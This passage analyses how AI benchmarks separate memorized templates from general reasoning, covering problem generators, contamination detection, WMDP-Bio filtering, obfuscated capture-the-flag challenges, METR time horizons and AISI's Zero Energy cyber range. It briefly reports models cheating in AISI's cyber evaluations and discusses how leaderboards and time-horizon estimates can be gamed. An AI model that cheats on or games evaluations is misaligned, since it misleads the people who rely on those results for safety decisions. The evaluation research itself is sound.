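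Scoring ideas by whether they match published work could reward conventional ideas and penalize good ones that nobody else had. But in *IdeaTaste*, expert reviewers who didn't know where the proposals came from gave the worst ratings to those whose ideas matched no human paper. This suggests that most of the unmatched ideas were weak, unless the reviewers shared the research communities' blind spots.

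A stronger check on expert labels would be to carry out both proposals for a sample of the pairs in TASTE and have new reviewers compare the results without knowing which proposal the original researcher preferred. The reviewers would still need judgement, but they would not have to guess how the experiments would turn out.

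## Whether generating new problems prevents memorization

Test questions published online can end up in the training data of later models. One way to avoid this is to use a generator, a program that writes new questions on demand. An early generator, for example, produced the Fermi problems in SYNTHFP. A model can't answer new questions by recalling memorized answers, but it can still solve them with a memorized template.

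### How a generator works

A generator makes all its random choices from a seed, a starting number. Different examiners can run identical tests by using the same seed, or get new questions by changing it. The examiner also picks settings that control the difficulty, such as the length of a list or the size of a puzzle. Given a seed of 7 and a length of 5, a generator of sorting problems might print 52, 11, 87, 30 and 64, then run an ordinary sorting program to get the answer.

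*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has generators for 44 kinds of problem: 29 easy ones, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers, 5 medium ones about number sequences, and 10 hard ones, including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks and 255 for 8.

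For sums and sorting, the program calculates the answer directly. For puzzles, BeyondBench uses a solver, a program that searches for every arrangement the rules allow. Some puzzles have many solutions. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. BeyondBench lists the solutions and accepts any of them. It also shrinks or skips problems whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit, since a model could fail those just because its answer was cut off.

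Srivastava and colleagues put the number of possible problems at more than 10¹⁵ for each task. If a model's training data contained N random problems out of M possible ones, the chance that at least one of n test questions was among them would be

1 − (1 − n ÷ M)ᴺ

With 10¹⁵ possible problems, a trillion in training and 1,000 in the test, the chance that at least one test problem also appeared in training is about 63%. But the expected overlap is one problem, so memorized answers could raise the score by only about 0.1 percentage points. Developers are unlikely to train on a trillion Sudoku puzzles, so the real overlap should be far smaller.

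The count of possible problems looks too high for some tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper claims more than 10¹⁸ problems, with 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and letters as peg names. If the destination is fixed, about 800,000 starting positions and 15,600 ways to letter three pegs give roughly 12 billion problems. That is still a lot to memorize, but ignoring the letters leaves only about 800,000.

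### Scores on BeyondBench

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They also gave some models a calculator, web search and the ability to run Python programs.

| Model | Easy, no tools | Medium, no tools | Hard, no tools | Hard, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 75.1% | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.7% | 64.4% | 41.4% | 69.4% |
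| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3% | 45.9% | 33.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3% | 33.6% | 22.3% | 69.9% |

The paper reports that GPT-5 beat the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 12 points on the hard tasks, but only GPT-5 had tools in that comparison. With the same tools, the two models tied, and without tools, GPT-OSS-120B was 9 points ahead.

Running programs helped most, raising GPT-5's score on full-sized Sudoku puzzles from 12.3% to 67.2%, presumably because a correct Sudoku program solves every puzzle in the family. Web search added only 1.5 points to GPT-5's score on the hard tasks, but 16.4 points on MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. This difference is good evidence that models can't look up the answers to generated problems.

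Scores often fell steeply as the puzzles grew. Most open models could solve puzzles with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. A constant error rate per move explains only part of this drop, since a model that solves 80% of five-disk puzzles would then solve about 64% of six-disk puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues infer that models lose track of where the disks are.

The Tower of Hanoi and many of the other tasks have well-known solution methods. Srivastava and colleagues say that such tasks test whether a model can execute a procedure. In the formula that splits a score into m, e and g, these tasks mostly measure e, how accurately a model applies a method it knows.

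The main results all use seed 42 so that every model faces the same problems. This makes the comparison fair, but it also fixes the questions, as in any other benchmark, and anyone can generate them with the free software. An examiner who wants questions that no model has seen has to choose a new seed and keep it private until the test is over.

### Public questions and new arithmetic

The case for generating new problems is strongest in mathematics. Several studies had found that reinforcement learning improved the Qwen2.5 models' scores on public tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Some researchers concluded that the models were already so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring out their ability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected instead that the models' training data had included the tests.

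In one experiment, models received the first 60% of each question and continued from there. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given less than 60% of this question, Qwen2.5-7B completed it and gave the right answer, 7.

| Test | Questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed exactly | Questions that Llama 3.1-8B completed exactly |
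|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after both models, and neither model could complete any of their questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The model very likely saw many of the MATH-500 questions in training.

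To get questions that could not have been in the training data, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator of arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94 ÷ 6) ÷ ((76 ÷ 4) ÷ (19 ÷ 5) − 35³) + 81²

which is about 8,586.0004. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and kept another 300 for validation. With rewards for accurate answers, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When the rewards went to wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

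The researchers conclude that random rewards had improved the model's MATH-500 score by making it retrieve memorized answers. They also found that the model did much worse on MATH-500 when its prompt used the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent learning only brought its score back to the level it reached without that format.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of memorization, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. New competition problems of the same difficulty would have been a better comparison. Still, the completion and arithmetic results both suggest memorization, so claims about training gains that rest on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 alone look doubtful.

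The successful training run also shows a weakness of generated tests. The 300 validation problems were new, but they came from the same generator as the 700 training problems, so the model could have learned a routine for long calculations that helps little with anything else.

### New seeds, same template

Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 problems produced by a generator with seed 123, divided equally among the easy, medium and hard tasks. They then tested the models on the usual problems from seed 42, none of which were in the training set.

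| Model | Easy, before and after | Medium, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6%, 89.2% | 30.3%, 68.4% | 16.4%, 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1%, 76.8% | 15.5%, 42.8% | 8.0%, 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5%, 94.2% | 63.4%, 81.4% | 52.1%, 66.8% |

The paper presents these results as proof that the benchmark resists cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B trained directly on the MATH test questions, its score rose from 52.4% to 97.8%, while practice on BeyondBench raised its overall score only from 36.1% to 57.4%. (The scores in the table imply an overall score of 62.1% after practice, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

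But 21 points is a large gain for a model that had seen none of the test questions. It put Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size, which scored 53.4% without training on these problems. Someone who compared the two scores without knowing about the training would draw the wrong conclusion about which model reasons better. A fifth of the training problems was enough to produce more than half of the gain.

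Srivastava and colleagues say their method protects only against memorizing exact problems, and they regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. That is reasonable if one thinks that applying a learned method counts as reasoning. But they trained and tested the models on the same 44 tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned anything that would help with a different task.

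### Published and private seeds

To look for leaks, examiners can draw two sets of seeds, publish one with the questions and answers it generates, and keep the other private. The same generator produces both sets of problems at the same difficulty, so a model that has seen neither should do about equally well on them. If a later model does much better on the published set, it has probably memorized some of the answers.

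Examiners can encourage a leak by posting the generated files where web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training data, are likely to find them. They then have to wait for developers to train new models on the data. Testing some older models first can show whether one set happens to be easier.

The comparison can detect memorized answers but not a memorized template, as some invented scores illustrate. The last column gives the score on a held-out family that needs a different method.

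| What the model trained on | Published seeds | Private seeds | Held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the published questions nor the generator | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The published questions | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Other questions from the same generator | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 50% |

A model that practised on the generator improves equally on both sets, so the gap between them stays at zero. In the last row, practice also makes the leak look smaller, because the model can now solve many of the published questions without having memorized them. Only the held-out family shows that the model hasn't become better at finding methods.

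A gap of zero is therefore hard to interpret. The files may never have reached the training data, the model may have seen them without memorizing them, or practice may have raised both scores. The test may also be too small to detect a gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when scores are near 50%, examiners need about 400 independent questions in each set. Grading many parts of each question doesn't solve this problem, since mistakes in one part tend to cause mistakes in the next.

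Other methods of detecting contamination look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence about questions it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that even brief reinforcement learning can weaken these signs while leaving scores inflated. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the test.

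### Giving every model the same practice

If evaluators can't tell which models have been trained on the test task, they can train all of them on it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their two main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

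They first asked whether newer models did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computing power in training. To find out, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is computing power, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead.

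The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

As a check, the researchers also recreated the lead artificially, using only the older models. They gave one copy of each model some practice and the other none, then gave both copies the full practice.

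| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with some practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Training on material that resembled the tests was enough by itself to produce a lead like that of the newer models, and both leads disappeared when the models being compared had the same amount of this training. The newer models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having had more of it.

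Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation for the newer models' lead, because changing the format of a test could create or remove it. On ARC, a science test, newer models had no lead when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer by itself. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D, the newer models led by 12 points on the same questions. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily at science.

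Equal practice also changed the rankings. Before the practice, the Qwen 1.5 models did better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models for a given amount of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same trend. The apparent progress since November 2023, relative to computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

The adjustment teaches every model the templates, which pushes m towards 1 for all of them. This makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make a score more informative about a model's ability to find methods. The examiner must also be able to train the models, which is often impossible with commercial ones.

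### Generators as training material

Models are already being trained on problem generators. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 generators written specifically for reinforcement learning. Each one produces problems, checks the model's answers and adjusts the difficulty to the model's ability. For example, a sorting generator starts with short lists and moves on to longer ones once the model gets 90% of the hardest current lists right.

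Training on all 400 raised the average score of one small model by 3.37 points on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic. Continuing the model's earlier training instead raised it by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing power.

Other groups do much the same. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes training on a pool of 300 generators and on combinations of them. *Reasoning Core* (2026) presents a collection for training models on generated problems with solutions, and mentions two others, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. *ReSyn* (2026) cites several studies in which training on a few hand-made templates also improved performance on competition mathematics, so the benefits can extend beyond the task families used in training.

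It is unclear how much commercial developers train on public generators. But the generators are free, produce unlimited problems and check answers automatically, which is what reinforcement learning needs. Evaluators should probably assume that a recent model was trained on any well-known generator.

### Holding out whole families

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training helps models solve problems from generators they have not practised on, which tests with new seeds could not have shown. They randomly set aside 50 of their 400 generators for testing only, with 50 problems from each, and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more generators did better on the 50 set aside.

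Even so, problems from a held-out generator may require a method that the model has practised elsewhere. In the collection, one generator produces list-sorting problems and another produces problems about counting the swaps in a particular sorting procedure. If one is in training and the other in the test, m isn't really zero. A stricter design would group the generators by solution method and hold out whole groups.

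Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, analysed mathematically what either kind of test can prove. In the simplest case, about 2,050 independent questions from one random source are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy on that source to within 3 points with 95% confidence, however the model works. The guarantee covers only that source, so accuracy on one generator's questions doesn't prove anything about accuracy on other families.

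Examiners need many more questions if they want a separate estimate for each problem family. If the families are unrelated, the total grows in proportion to the number of families. For 100 unrelated families, a standard calculation gives about 4,600 questions per family, or 460,000 in total, for all the estimates to be within 3 percentage points at once.

The cost is much lower if the sources overlap, because one answer can then count towards several estimates. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that for m sources, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of questions needed is at most proportional to

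(1 + V) × log(m ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

V measures how badly a single pool of questions represents the different sources. If each source draws evenly from its own half of one shared pool, V is at most 1, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of m. Sorting problems and Sudoku puzzles share no questions, so results on one can't replace results on the other.

An examiner may instead want to know how well a model does on unfamiliar families in general. The effective sample size then depends mainly on the number of families. If a model's accuracy varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 50 random families has a standard error of about 4 points. The result also applies only to families like those in the collection.

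Claims that a model always follows a rule are harder still to prove. A model could be right on every question except a few that the examiner never asks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski consider a model that takes any of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an examiner who can see only its answers. If the examiner asks T questions and

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ ÷ 4

then no strategy can reliably estimate the number of failures to within M for every possible model, provided that n is large enough. To see why, take a model with about a million inputs (n = 20) that fails on 261 of them, all in a block at an unknown place. It will pass 1,000 tests without a mistake about three quarters of the time, just as a perfect model would.

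The theorem assumes that the examiner knows almost nothing about how the model might fail. For some simple kinds of rule, any error affects half of all inputs, so a few random tests will find it. An examiner who knows the likely template also needs only a few tests. Suppose 250 of the 249,500 ordered pairs in "How many X fit in Y?" are like the flagpole and the bus. A model that always divides the volumes would get all 250 wrong and could still score 99.9%. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all of them about 37% of the time, but an examiner who suspected the template could expose it with a handful of long, thin objects.

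## What this means for tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example by breaking into computer networks. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Whether the model reasons may not matter much for those decisions, because a model that has only memorized how to exploit one common weakness could still break into every network that has it.

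This suggests a third view, that a recalled method is a capability if it works in the real world, whether or not applying it counts as reasoning. An examiner who dismisses a high score as memorization may therefore misjudge the risk, even if the model did rely on memorization.

### Familiar threats and new ones

How far this view holds depends on how a model succeeds on the test and what the real threat requires. The table shows what a high score means in each case.

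| How the model succeeds on the test | The threat needs only familiar methods | The threat needs a new method |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls a method | The danger is real, so dismissing the score gives false reassurance | The score is a false alarm |
| It has general skill | The danger is real | The danger is real |

The third view is right about familiar threats, where it doesn't matter whether a model succeeds by recall or by reasoning. It is wrong when a model recalls methods that solve the test but not the problems an attacker would face.

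Low scores can mislead too. In the formula score = m·e + (1 − m)·g, m is the chance that the model knows the template for a test question, and e and g are its success rates with and without a template. Let w be the chance that it knows a template for a task that a real attacker would need done. If e and g are the same in the world as on the test, then

success at real tasks = w·e + (1 − w)·g

and the test overstates this by

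(m − w) × (e − g)

Suppose a model solves 95% of familiar problems (e) and 5% of unfamiliar ones (g). If nearly all the test questions are familiar (m = 0.9) but few of the real tasks are (w = 0.2), the model scores 86% but would succeed at only 23% of the real tasks. The score is a false alarm. If the examiners instead use mostly unfamiliar problems to rule out recall (m = 0.1), while most real harm uses well-known methods (w = 0.8), the model scores 14% but would succeed at 77% of the real tasks. Holding out whole task families is a good way to measure general skill, but a safety test that did nothing else could give false reassurance.

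The assumption that e is the same in real work as in tests is doubtful, because tests are usually tidier. A model may recall a method perfectly and still fail to carry it out on a system that is badly documented or partly broken.

One objection to the third view is that a method in the training data is often public, so people could find it without the model, and the risk depends on how much more they can do with the model's help. This objection is fair for facts anyone can look up, but it is weaker when the model carries out the method itself, quickly and cheaply, for someone who couldn't have followed the instructions.

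Defenders can also read about familiar methods and fix the weaknesses they exploit. As they do, w falls and a model that only recalls those methods becomes less dangerous, but a model with general skill can look for another weakness. How a model succeeds therefore affects how long it stays dangerous, even if it doesn't affect how dangerous the model is on the day of the test.

The decision also depends on how harmful each error would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is nine times as harmful as restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Evidence of memorization might lower that probability from 60% to 20%, but restricting the model would still be the better choice.

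### Right answers without the questions

Recall matters most directly in tests of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The test covers knowledge that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself, and it doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm.

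They suspected that models could do well on this test without the knowledge it tests, so they gave three other models only the answer options, without the questions. The three models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, while guessing among four options would score 25%. Even the rule "pick the longest answer", a template-only baseline, scored 46%.

All three models chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they were probably using many of the same cues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed those 405 and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

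| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The model with the weak filter scored 16 points above guessing on the full test but only 9 points above on the robust version. A regulator who saw only the full score could have concluded that the filter left much more knowledge in place than it did.

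However, the 405 questions do seem to measure some knowledge of biology. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on those questions and by 9 points on the others. Removing biology from the training text should have made little difference on the 405 if models could answer them only through test-taking tricks. Many answer options are statements about biology, and a model that knows the subject can reject the false ones without seeing the question. Removing the 405 therefore probably reduces false alarms but also loses some real information. The drop on the remaining questions may also have been smaller because they were too hard for any of these small models, which would leave less room for accuracy to fall.

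A second version of the test deals with the cues more directly by presenting each answer to the model separately. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each one and take the most probable as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions, and on those the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, which would lower scores for a reason unrelated to biology. To check, the researchers trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on the same additional set of about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the robust test, and the gap between them remained.

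Testing only recall can also give false reassurance. The filtered models could recall little about the subject, but they did well on another set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could find the same abstract, so a model that only repeats it adds little.

The choice of safeguard here depends on how the model succeeded. Removing text from the training data can prevent recall, and in this case the effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on related papers, but removal doesn't take away a model's general ability to use what it reads.

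### Security challenges in disguise

Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do as well as what it knows. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, a program or system with a deliberate weakness that the solver exploits to recover secret text, called the flag. Many challenges come from public competitions, so models may have seen the solutions.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models rely on the look of a familiar challenge. Most of the researchers work at Imperial College London or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a Python program without changing what it does. It can rename everything in the program, add irrelevant comments, or insert loops, conditions or functions that have no effect. It can also combine these changes, or run the program through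 an obfuscator, which encrypts its text and compresses the code.

The study used 16 challenges from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, with 24 versions of each, including the original. Each of the 13 configurations of nine models attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 attempts.

| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
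| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The 98% score is weak evidence of how good the models are at hacking, because Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that leading models could already solve. The changes in the score are more informative. Renaming everything lowered the score by less than one percentage point, so the models weren't recognising challenges by the names in the code.

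Every version keeps the original weakness and the original way of exploiting it. These are surface variants, so a model with a stored solution template could in principle solve them all. To test whether a model stops using the familiar solution when it no longer works, the examiners would need hard perturbations, such as versions with the known weakness repaired and a different one left in place.

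The lower scores mostly reflect models running out of tokens, so they aren't evidence that the disguise fooled the models. In 97.9% of failures, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, while only 1.1% of failures came from submitting three wrong flags. With all four additions, the models used their tools about twice as often as on the original programs, mostly to search through the longer code. AISI reported in 2026 that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. An attacker can pay for more tokens, so a low score under a tight limit may be falsely reassuring.

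The obfuscator also forces the model to undo the compression before it can read the program. In one attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 did this and then solved the challenge fairly easily. In another, a syntax error in its own script led it down several wrong paths, and it had used most of its tokens by the time the script worked. Some of the fall in performance therefore comes from difficulty unpacking code, which the original solution doesn't require.

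The averages don't show how much success varied between challenges. For three of the 16, the solver only has to run the program it receives, and the models did so however the challenge was obfuscated. If they always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was about 5% to 12% after obfuscation. The 384 versions also represent at most 12 different solutions, because five of the Intercode challenges have the same one-line description of their solution.

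Success on the renamed programs is weak evidence of reasoning but stronger evidence of danger. Real programs that share a weakness also differ in their names and layout, so a memorized method that still works despite those differences could work on many targets. These challenges are too simple to be alarming by themselves, but a model that solved serious ones in the same way would be dangerous even if it had only one method.

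### Task families in METR's time horizons

Some evaluators already account for related tasks carrying less information than unrelated ones. METR, a research non-profit, groups its tasks into families when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

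The tasks are mostly software engineering, so a time horizon doesn't measure any particular harm, but it has become important in debates about risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's graph of time horizons helped inspire calls to slow AI development.

METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

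Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. For example, if α is 3 and β is 0.5, the time horizon is 64 minutes.

METR's current collection has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR weights each task by 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, to keep large families from dominating the curve. A family of nine tasks therefore has a total weight of 3, compared with 9 if the tasks were unweighted and 1 if every family counted equally.

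This compromise matches the formula for effective sample size, giving √n, when the correlation within a family is 1 ÷ (1 + √n), which is 0.25 for a family of nine. At the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu measured for reworded school problems, nine tasks would be worth only 1.3 independent ones, less than half their combined weight of 3. At a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth 5, more than that weight. Tasks in METR's families probably differ more than school problems with new names and numbers do, so a correlation below 0.74 is plausible.

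The weights can't correct for practice, though, because a model that had practised on all 79 families would get a long time horizon whatever the weights were.

Models may also recall public solutions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a reanalysis that used only fully private tasks from HCAST, the largest part of METR's collection. Three early models, including GPT-2, had never completed any of these tasks, so the reanalysis couldn't give them a time horizon. The private tasks may just have been too long for those models, since the reanalysis also dropped METR's set of very short tasks, so the result doesn't prove that their other successes came from recall. The contributor also distrusts some of the human completion times. For example, METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

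*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that METR's time horizons are vulnerable to task contamination. In 2025, the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. A developer who trained a model on those topics, even unintentionally, could lengthen its time horizon considerably.

A commenter replied that the estimates don't rest on a handful of tasks, since the trend covers six years and researchers have found similar exponential trends in other data. The commenter accepted that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game.

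The reply works well against concerns about noise, but less well against concerns about practice on similar tasks. With 14 independent tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, but these errors should go in both directions and mostly cancel over many models. If each generation of models trains on more tasks like METR's, however, the errors all go in the same direction and grow with time, which would make progress look faster than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this kind of bias on two other tests, where most of the newer models' advantage disappeared after equal practice. Similar trends in other data are reassuring only if developers haven't been training models for those tests too.

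If models were mostly recalling methods, they should do better on tasks that need only known approaches than on other tasks of the same length. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for effects of this kind and found little. Whether a task needed only known approaches was the only factor that had a significant effect in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of several measures. Because the paper tested several factors, that result could easily be chance. The collection may also contain too few tasks that need a new approach for the comparison to find much.

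METR's tasks also differ from real work in ways that affect e, a model's accuracy with a known method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as needing outside context. The average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8. Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's 2025 paper, so a long time horizon could be a false alarm about what they would do in messy real settings.

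The collection also has few hard tasks left. Of the 31 tasks that METR estimates would take a person eight hours or more, only five have times measured from people doing them. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that there were relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. A long time horizon then depends on a few of the hardest tasks, so practice on two or three task families could change it a great deal.

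Even without contamination, equal steps on METR's scale don't mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a rule that required new safeguards after every tenfold increase, the gain in ability between one set of safeguards and the next would vary widely.

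### A network with no planted way in

Tests of hacking have moved towards tasks that should have no template. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges and then started building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The public challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems.

Testing a model on a newly built network keeps it from reusing memorized answers, but the network may still follow a familiar template. In AISI's usual ranges, experts plant weaknesses and arrange them in a chain from the first point of access to the goal. A model that has learned how such chains usually go can predict that a route exists and roughly what it involves.

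Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has no such chain. AISI built it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the network's protected research systems in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

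Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the title was not typical. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for that model, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These successes are hard to explain by a template. The designers had planted no solution for a training example to match, and the models received a goal with no hints about how to reach it. The models' intermediate steps are also evidence against a template, and are more informative here than the success rate. In the technical report that Zorz quotes, AISI says the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had led to this behaviour.

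The models drew on a lot of recalled knowledge about network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and presumably already knew some of the individual techniques. But they also needed a plan for using those techniques on an unfamiliar network. Small models that have practised single operations often fail when a task combines them, whereas these models combined what they had learned from different systems over many hours.

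The result could overstate the danger to a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what users of the public versions could do. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an attack, and AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. But AISI notes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' performance.

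A fault in the network also gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. This made the test easier, but it doesn't make recall a more likely explanation, since the designers didn't know about the fault. It also makes it harder to distinguish solving the test from exploiting a mistake in it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can raise a score without showing any skill that an attacker could use. But an attacker could use the skill of exploiting a misconfigured router, because real networks have those too.

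Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 faced the same systems with the same fault, which makes the effective sample size for that question close to one.

Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for tests on more networks. On the third view, that is reasonable whether the models recalled or invented their methods, because the methods worked. The distinction matters more for what defenders should do next. Blocking a few known techniques would protect most networks for a while if the models' success depended on them, but models with general skill would try another way in.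 AISI could test this by correcting the router, repairing every weakness the models used, and running them again on the same network.
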